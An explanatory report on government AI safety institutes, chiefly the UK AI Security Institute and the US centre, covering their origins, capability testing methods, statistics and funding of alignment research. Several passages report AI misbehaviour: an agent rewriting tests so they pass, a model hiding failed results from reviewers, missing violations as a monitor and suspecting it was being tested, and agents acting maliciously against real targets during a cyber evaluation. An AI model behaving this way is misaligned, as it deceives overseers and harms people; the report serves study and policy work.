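# National public research programmes on frontier AI risk: what they should fund and how they are organised

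## What national programmes on frontier AI risk are and how they began

In a national programme on frontier AI risk, a government funds and directs research on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Its own scientists may do the work, or it may give grants to universities and other bodies. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which belongs to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. More than a hundred technical staff there test leading AI models before and after companies release them, and the institute also funds outside researchers. It describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The United States has a smaller counterpart in its Commerce Department (the US centre). Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia also have such bodies, and an international network connects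 the national institutes.

Governments also fund AI research that the term doesn't cover. Britain's National Health Service, for example, runs trials of AI that helps doctors find breast cancer sooner, with the aim of using AI well in clinics. Programmes on frontier risk study what harm the most capable systems might cause, or help someone else cause, and how to prevent it.

### The main terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in late 2026 are the newest systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments used much the same definition in the declaration they signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, at the first world summit on AI safety. They also included some systems built for a particular kind of task, if these had equally dangerous abilities. Because the definition is relative, a model no longer qualifies once more capable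 ones appear, and a programme has to test each new generation.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the frontier closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Ministers can use such figures to estimate roughly how long a dangerous skill stays with a few companies before it is available to anyone with the hardware.

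Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. A developer might train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and run software that flags users who keep asking. Researchers test safeguards mostly by attacking them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, conceded that safeguards at the time could not prevent determined people from misusing AI systems.

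Alignment research deals with the different problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. Nobody has misused the system, and a refusal would not have helped. Alignment researchers try to find out why training produces such behaviour and how to train it away. The AI Security Institute asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable.

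Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, so that a government can find flaws while the developer still has time to fix them. The UK institute has tested leading models this way. However, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a September 2026 news item, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

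### The first institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutional model to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products. The government provided an initial £100 million and said the taskforce would help the UK build and adopt safe AI, so promoting the technology was part of the idea from the beginning. In September 2023 ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

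The same year, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. According to Sunak, the three men told him that their systems were improving faster and faster, at a speed that surprised even them, and would affect the state, the labour market and national security. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. It has evaluated frontier systems since that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

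The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. During its G7 presidency in 2023, Japan had led the Hiroshima Process, an effort by the G7 countries to agree on international rules for AI.

Other governments adopted the idea in looser forms. The European Union opened its AI Office in early 2024 and gave it powers over the whole European AI market, which no safety institute had. Singapore gave the job to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada promised C$50 million, and France set up a centre for AI evaluation but put more weight on innovation than Britain had. In China several organisations formed an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement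 in it and did not count it as an equivalent. More governments have joined since. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with an Australian AI Safety Institute, and a month later the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security.

### Why governments wanted research of their own

In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and presented three arguments for public research.

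Developers studied the safety of their own systems, but the research was uneven and followed no common standard. Only a handful of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models. Most of this evaluation took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

Officials also argued that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester must know what real help would look like, and states guard that information closely. The paper concluded that only governments could run national security evaluations.

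Governments also needed to understand AI for themselves, because at the time they understood it too poorly to write effective policy or regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, later made the same point in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that the state was building the capability to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state had inspectors, starting with four for thousands of mills.

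Of the three grounds, uneven company research is a reason to have outside testers, but a university or charity could supply them. The need for understanding is a reason for the government to employ scientists, whatever they study. Only secrecy is a reason for the state to do the testing itself, and it applies to a limited set of dangers, chiefly weapons and cyber-attacks. Secrecy has little bearing on who should do alignment research. The founding paper argued for funding that work because public money should go to promising research that companies and universities were neglecting.

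Officials also hoped to make the UK a global hub for safety research, and they expected safer AI to spread faster through the economy.

The government said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do, and might have fundamental limitations as a way of assessing risk. This was one reason it gave the institute a second function, basic safety research, alongside testing. The third function was to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell one another, and the government thought a public body might serve as a trusted go-between.

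### The picture in 2024

By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. They treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three were technical institutions inside government, with no regulatory powers and a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. Araujo and colleagues defended this narrow mandate by arguing that AI in medicine or transport is a matter for the agencies that already oversee those sectors, whereas frontier models change so quickly that a government needs a dedicated body to keep up.

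They also described three core functions:

- Research, which was mostly empirical and aimed at particular problems. It included evaluations, basic safety research and efforts to build up the field.
- Standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that influence how companies and others behave. Japan and the US kept to voluntary procedures, while the EU's AI Office could set standards that feed into regulation.
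- Cooperation, in which an institute connects government, industry and society, convenes other countries and helps scientists reach a shared view of the risks.

All three involved evaluations. An institute would develop tests, write guidance on running them, and work with its counterparts abroad on both.

Critics of the model were already making three complaints, according to Araujo and colleagues. Some analysts thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing organisations, particularly standards bodies. Others worried that a close relationship with AI companies, though productive, could compromise the institutes' impartiality. The third complaint was that the institutes had become too specialised, with some critics wanting more attention to national competitiveness and innovation, and others to fairness and bias. Within months, the American government had rewritten its institute's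 mission to move towards competitiveness, and the British government had rewritten its own to rule out a focus on bias.

### New names and new missions

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) repeated the security rationale in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

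Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. The founding paper only partly supports these statements. In 2023 the government listed four early priorities for evaluation: abilities that criminals or hostile states could exploit, the strength of safeguards, the loss of human control, and effects on society. The last included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which Kyle later set aside. Most of the other topics remained. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, kept dangers "from the models themselves" within the institute's mission, alongside misuse by people. The institute's current research topics include whether models could copy themselves or evade control, how they might influence people's views, and how society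 can become more resilient as AI spreads.

In July 2026, the UK prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute's parent ministry, and moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops and tests mitigations.

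The United States made a sharper break. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

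Other tasks on the list had more to do with rivalry between states. The centre was to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. In an opinion piece written the next day, Carvao (2025) read the announcement as continuing the commitment to standards but shifting the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to hold innovators to national security standards without limiting them by those standards. By March 2026, the centre's stated focus areas were the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the secure deployment and protection of American systems (NIST, 2026). Testing for dangerous capabilities was not a separate focus area, although it remained on the centre's official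 list of tasks.

The American centre's latest name comes from an executive order. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to all federal departments and agencies, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some of them still using the old term in December. By 12 October the press was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

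The centre's situation changed more than its mission did. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, said the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, so the story's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. Members of Congress had asked more narrowly about the centre's reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

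The safety mandate has changed more than the other traits that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024. The British and American bodies are still technical and part of government, but both have moved closer to the head of government. Neither has become a regulator. The US centre works through voluntary agreements, and the UK institute does research and develops mitigations. The UK institute's role could change, as Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" and that the institute would help to shape technical standards.

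### Four choices

A government that pays for this research has to decide what to study, what legal power, if any, should support it, whether to use its own staff or give grants to outside researchers, and what to share with other countries. The UK institute studies topics from cyber-attacks to the resilience of society, while the US centre limits its evaluations of national security risks to dangers that officials can demonstrate. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, unlike institutes that depend on companies' consent. In 2023 the UK government promised to make its institute's work available to the world, but in the statement of February 2025 ministers promised to share it with allies.

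## The case for measuring dangerous capabilities first

The case for testing first is that most of a government's other decisions about frontier AI depend on what the models can do. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is better at hacking than any before it. Ministers could ask the company to wait, arrange early access for defenders of hospitals and power grids, or let the release go ahead. If they underestimate the model's hacking ability, criminals may have it before the defenders are ready, and if they overestimate it, they delay a tool that the defenders could have used. Ministers can't tell which mistake they are making unless somebody has measured that ability.

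A ministry that wants to fund defences has to know which attacks models can already help with and which are still years away. A scientist who claims to have built a strong safeguard needs someone to test it by attacking it. Supporters of testing can therefore accept that alignment research and studies of social harm are worthwhile, but argue that measurement should come first because the results show where the rest of the money should go and, later, whether it achieved anything.

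Companies already test their own models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, gives several reasons for adding public tests. An outside tester has no commercial stake in the result or in the choice of which dangers to look for, and may find weaknesses that the developer's staff missed. Repeated tests also let officials follow trends and see changes coming. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to do them. In 2023 the best models managed tasks for an apprentice with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that normally require ten years or more.

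In 2023 the British government gave the need for secrecy as the reason the state should run some tests itself. That need arises before anyone writes a test, because testers first have to work out how someone would cause harm. The institute calls this risk modelling, and it often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them.

The United States also draws on its security agencies. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the US centre lists automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, but it coordinates work on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities across several agencies. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from May 2026, describes a new interagency task force that will assess models for national security risks before their release. Leading American developers agreed to submit models to it.

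Not all of this work has to be secret, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that the company Scale AI produced with the US centre. It should help government agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. A private firm can evidently build and publish some tests in a sensitive field. The state's advantage is greatest where publishing the questions would be dangerous.

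### The UK institute's research agenda

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists three things the UK institute considers when choosing topics: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to deliver a solution. The second fits the government's decision to leave out bias, since recruitment software can treat applicants unfairly without being close to the frontier.

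The agenda has six risk domains:

- Cyber misuse is the use of AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- Dual-use science covers scientific skills that benefit medicine and industry but that someone could also misuse. The institute gives no details of this work because of its sensitivity.
- Criminal misuse includes crimes such as fraud and embezzlement. Researchers wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, and reworded them to make a large set. A language model then sorted the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.
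- Autonomous systems research asks whether AI could take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Researchers divide a worrying ability into smaller skills and test each one in a simulated setting.
- Societal resilience concerns what happens as businesses and public services come to depend on AI. The institute began this work in 2025.
- Human influence covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. In one study, a player has to work out another player's gender by chatting, knowing that the other may be lying. A chatbot can take either role.

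Two teams support research in all the domains. The science of evaluations team challenges the institute's own claims and methods, and develops statistics for cases where data are scarce. The capabilities post-training team tries to get the best possible performance out of models that developers have already trained, because tests that reflect only casual use might miss what a determined user could get a model to do.

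The agenda also covers remedies, but the institute describes an understanding of the risks as the foundation of its research.

### From a threat to a piece of advice

Work on cyber misuse starts with a threat scenario. The institute's researchers consult the National Cyber Security Centre (the government's cyber-defence agency) and other specialists about how AI might help someone do serious damage. The scenario might be an attack on critical national infrastructure, or a criminal business that uses AI to run profitable attacks on a much larger scale.

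The researchers then define the capabilities a model would need for the scenario to become realistic. An attacker may have to gather intelligence on a target, find a flaw in its software and write a tool to exploit it. A step at which most would-be attackers now fail is a bottleneck, and a model that removes one matters more than a model that speeds up an easy step. The researchers also want to know how much expertise a person needs to get this help from the model.

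For these capabilities, the team writes tasks that a computer can mark. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, with tasks ranging in difficulty up to about the level of a cybersecurity expert. A common format, capture the flag, comes from hacking competitions. The model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and software checks whether it succeeded. For open questions, another language model marks the answers against a rubric from human experts, and the team uses the experts' own scores to calibrate the marking. AISI's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes such question-and-answer tests as the institute's broadest and fastest. For a full assessment, the institute always combines them with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials.

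A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore need capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the best a model can do. They might give the model a command line, have it write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after their release.

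How hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities depends on the attacker in the scenario. A lone fraudster may only type questions into a chat window, while a hostile state can build software around the model and pay for thousands of attempts. The same model can therefore have several correct scores, one for each kind of attacker.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score, the prompts come to fit those tasks, and the score won't carry over to new ones. The UK institute therefore uses separate tasks for refining prompts and for scoring. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends this.

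Even a well-elicited score supports only some conclusions. Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions about linear algebra, from abstract constructs that can only be inferred, such as mathematical reasoning. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. In cyber misuse the gap is wide. A model that captures a flag in a test has broken into a system that the testers made sure could be broken into, whereas the threat scenario may involve a water company with old equipment, staff on watch and no guaranteed way in. Keller, Steed and Bergman complain in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US centre, that many evaluations do not state precisely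 what they measured, let alone show that the measurement was valid.

The institute has two ways of bringing the tests closer to the scenario. One is expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work with the model by hand to find the upper limit of its abilities and the least human help it needs to finish a task. Some sessions follow set steps, and others start from a broad goal to see how far the model gets. The institute found that probing gives a better picture than automated tests of what a sophisticated attacker could do, although testers usually try each scenario only once.

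The other is a simulated network, or cyber range, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack. A model may manage every step separately and still fail to link them together, which short tasks would not reveal.

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps human users, by comparing people who have the model with people who have the internet but no AI model. In 2025 the institute planned such studies with less skilled participants, to learn whether AI would let people commit cybercrimes they could not commit before. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the researchers must again show that they measure what matters. Methods are still unsettled, and NIST's US guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is only a draft.

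The institute then judges the risk by comparing the results with those of people and earlier models, and considering which scenarios have become more plausible. In 2024 it described a longer-term ambition to set in advance which results count as crossing a danger threshold, which would make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results. Even a firm result about a model leaves part of the risk unknown, because the damage also depends on how many people want to attack and how good the targets' defences are.

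The research agenda names three ways its findings should have an effect. Under "state awareness", the institute informs policymakers, security agencies and allied governments. The Home Office, for example, could use findings on criminal misuse to decide where police need more resources. The institute also turns results into standards and protocols that it hopes companies and other countries will adopt. Finally, it acts as a technical partner to developers, telling them which capabilities are worrying and where their safeguards failed. For cyber misuse, it has worked on sets of prompts that are harmful or harmless on balance, which can help companies decide what their models should refuse.

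### What rigour costs

Testers often have little time before a release. In its 2024 post, the institute described a pilot system with three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

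A worrying or surprising result in one tier of tests triggers the next tier. This saves effort, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous capability, nobody runs the slower tests that might find it. The institute called it an open question how far quick tests can replace slower ones.

Precision is expensive too. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 independent tasks. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, it would probably have scored somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is

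margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks that the model passed and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the square root is 0.049 and the margin is 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. The model's true pass rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 70%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks that would cut the margin to 3 points:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin² = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,024

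Reducing the margin of error to about a third of its width takes roughly ten times as many tasks. Someone has to write and check every task, and expert-level cyber tasks require an expert to do this.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If researchers reword one criminal request ten times, they learn much less than they would from ten unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

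The most realistic tests tend to have the fewest attempts. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simple formula is unreliable for such small samples, but a standard alternative, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are therefore too few to establish which model is better at the task. The results do show that both can complete the attack, which may be all a minister needs to know. Ten failures would have been less conclusive, because a model that succeeds one time in four will still sometimes fail ten times in a row.

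Better statistical methods can reduce the cost of testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between test items. NIST illustrated the approach with data from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The UK institute has released a tool that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable.

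Evaluators usually cap the computing power that a model can spend on a task. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Using more tasks can make an estimate of capability more precise, but the estimate may still be too low if the cap is tight.

The US centre has begun to set out good practice for automated benchmarks, the cheapest kind of test. It released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

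*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. Evaluators should write down what they are measuring and how they will use the results, and record whether a benchmark measures the capability directly or through a proxy. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The centre treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because a model may look up the answers. It considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less effective where people take part in the task.

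Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the guide's structure but argues that it concentrates too much on accuracy. The Princeton researchers studied 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that, among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time, so users can plan around them, or on different tasks each time. The researchers want evaluators to run every task several times, vary the wording and report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

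How much this criticism matters to a national programme depends on the danger. A hacker whose first attempt fails can often try again, so a test for misuse should look for the model's best performance. For an agent that helps run a power grid, a rare disastrous error matters more, and an average score could hide it.

### What the tests leave out

The founding paper's warnings about the limits of tests still applied in 2024, when the UK institute judged the science of testing too young to certify any system as safe. The institute chose which models to test partly by how much computing power was used to train them, and admitted that this could miss other risky systems. Its first tests of criminal misuse used only single text requests and recorded whether the model complied, but not whether its help would have worked.

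A programme that concentrates on testing before release also learns little about what happens after it. Keller and colleagues write that evaluators often neglect the effects of AI systems in real use, and they consider it an open question how well early tests predict later harm.

Testing a model at full strength can itself be dangerous. During a cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute in 2026, AI agents took malicious action against real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards to see the models' maximum capability. The institute described these choices as common practice in frontier evaluations. It has since changed the security of its tests, which adds to their cost.

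### Whether measuring a danger reduces it

Sceptics can object that measuring a danger does not reduce it. A government could spend years refining its measurements while models became more capable of harm.

Supporters of testing reply that findings change what people do. A developer that learns of a weak safeguard before release can strengthen it. Defenders can use the measured lag between closed and open-weight models to plan. The capabilities being tested can also help defenders directly. Engineers at the AI Security Institute had frontier models search the institute's own research platform for configuration mistakes. One model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The search cost less than £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack.

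This reply is convincing where a remedy exists and somebody is willing to apply it. The institute cannot order a company to delay a release or repair a model, so some of its findings may have no effect on the product. The most serious dangers may have no remedy. The institute's own agenda states that no known method reliably prevents sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. Ministers might learn from a good test that such a system had arrived, but by then they would need the results of research begun years earlier.

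## The case for funding research on making AI systems safe

On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK institute, sent the prime minister a four-page warning, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026).

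The directors were also worried about timing. AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. As AI systems take over more of this work, development may speed up and become harder for people to monitor. The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read this conclusion, with its caveat, to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne, one of the MPs, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

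Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers hope to use AI models to supervise other models, and these figures suggest that such supervisors can miss many violations. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

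Supporters of alignment research want governments to spend most of a national programme's budget on alignment research and safeguards now, because remedies take years to develop. They want tests used mainly to find out whether the methods work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, said in 2025 that alignment research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development.

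But a shortage of methods doesn't prove that money will produce them. Researchers may lack promising ideas, or may need more time than they have. The directors also run a body that funds alignment research, so they have an interest in its budget. Burnham's immediate response was to call for international agreement on human control, openness and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also cites £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it mentions no new money for alignment research.

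### Why companies may pay too little

The economic case for public funding is that safety research can be a public good, meaning many can use it at once and it is hard to keep from those who did not pay for it.

Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs £10 million to develop and is worth £4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain £20 million, twice the cost. But a firm that developed the method on its own would spend £10 million to gain £4 million, so no firm will do so.

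The five could share the cost. If the results are open to all, though, each firm does better when the others pay:

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4 |

A group of three firms could stay together, because if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing. But every firm would rather be one of the two outside the group, and the research may not happen while each waits for the others. A government can avoid this problem by paying the 10 from taxes and publishing the method.

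The public also gains if the method prevents an accident that would have hurt people outside the industry. Let V be the value to developers, B the benefit to everyone else, p the chance that the research succeeds and c its cost. The research is worth funding if

p × (V + B) > c

With V = 20, c = 10 and no wider benefit, the research needs a more than 50% chance of success to be worth funding. If the wider benefit, B, is 180, it needs only a more than 5% chance. Governments can therefore justify funding research that is too unlikely to succeed for any group of companies to fund. But the case depends heavily on B, and nobody has a good way to measure the harm that an unproven method might prevent.

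The case for public funding is weaker for safeguards than for alignment research. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for help making nerve agents protects its own reputation, so it has a reason to fund that work itself. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download one and remove its refusals. Safeguards that withstand such tampering would bring the developer little benefit but could benefit the public a great deal.

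### Three ways the argument can fail

Companies may fund the research without public support. If the method in the example were worth 12 to one firm, that firm would pay the 10 itself and a public grant would add nothing. Firms have commercial reasons to work on alignment, since customers won't give an agent access to their accounts if it invents results. OpenAI has given money to the UK institute's alignment fund and describes the gift as a complement to its internal work. This contribution shows that the simple example is too pessimistic. Still, firms have the strongest reason to fix faults that annoy customers today, and less reason to study failures that would appear only in much stronger systems or to develop methods that make a product slower.

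Public funders can ask for work that companies would not have done. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI security, including attempts to get past safeguards. According to the institute's *Grants*, proposals had to offer research that would not otherwise happen. This condition is right but hard to check, because every applicant has a reason to say they meet it.

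A company that pays for research may also keep the results secret. If all five firms develop the method separately, they spend 50 on something that could have cost 10. If only one does, the other four firms' models do not benefit. This strengthens the case for public money, provided that grant holders publish. Publication can weaken some safeguards, however, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get round it.

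The most serious objection is that developers may use safety methods to build stronger models. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, and the technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Suppose a method halves the risk from any model it is used on, and a company therefore feels safe enough to release a model that would otherwise be twice as dangerous as its last one. The public is then no safer than before.

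At least one project that the UK institute funds could advance both safety and capability. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University want to make training more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer models. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. A funder can't avoid such overlap entirely, but it can prefer projects that would add more to control than to capability.

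### Which research to fund

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which researchers from several countries drew up after a conference in Singapore in April 2025, divides the field into three areas: measuring risk (assessment), building systems that are trustworthy from the start (development), and monitoring and intervening once a system is running (control). The researchers treated these areas as layers of protection, so that if one fails another may hold, and did not rank them. They paid special attention to research that rivals would gain from sharing, as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

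In a survey from the same year for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Joe O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate 105 lines of work on the reliability and security of AI for importance and tractability. Monitoring AI agents came near the top, but so did tests for deception and for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, which weakens the case for spending mainly on remedies. However, the sample was small, and tractability counted towards the score. A funder that follows such a ranking will favour work with quick, visible results, although the public-good argument is strongest for work without them.

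The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions that the institute's grants for alignment research address. The first is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second is how to prevent such actions by systems that may attempt them, for example by limiting what an agent can do without approval. Work on prevention protects against failures in design. It may also produce useful results sooner, because a developer can restrict and monitor a model without understanding why it misbehaves. But prevention gets harder as models become better at evading restrictions.

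### The Alignment Project

The UK institute launched this fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others joined, and the total rose to £27 million. The UK directs the fund but provides only part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which raises a question about the fund's independence.

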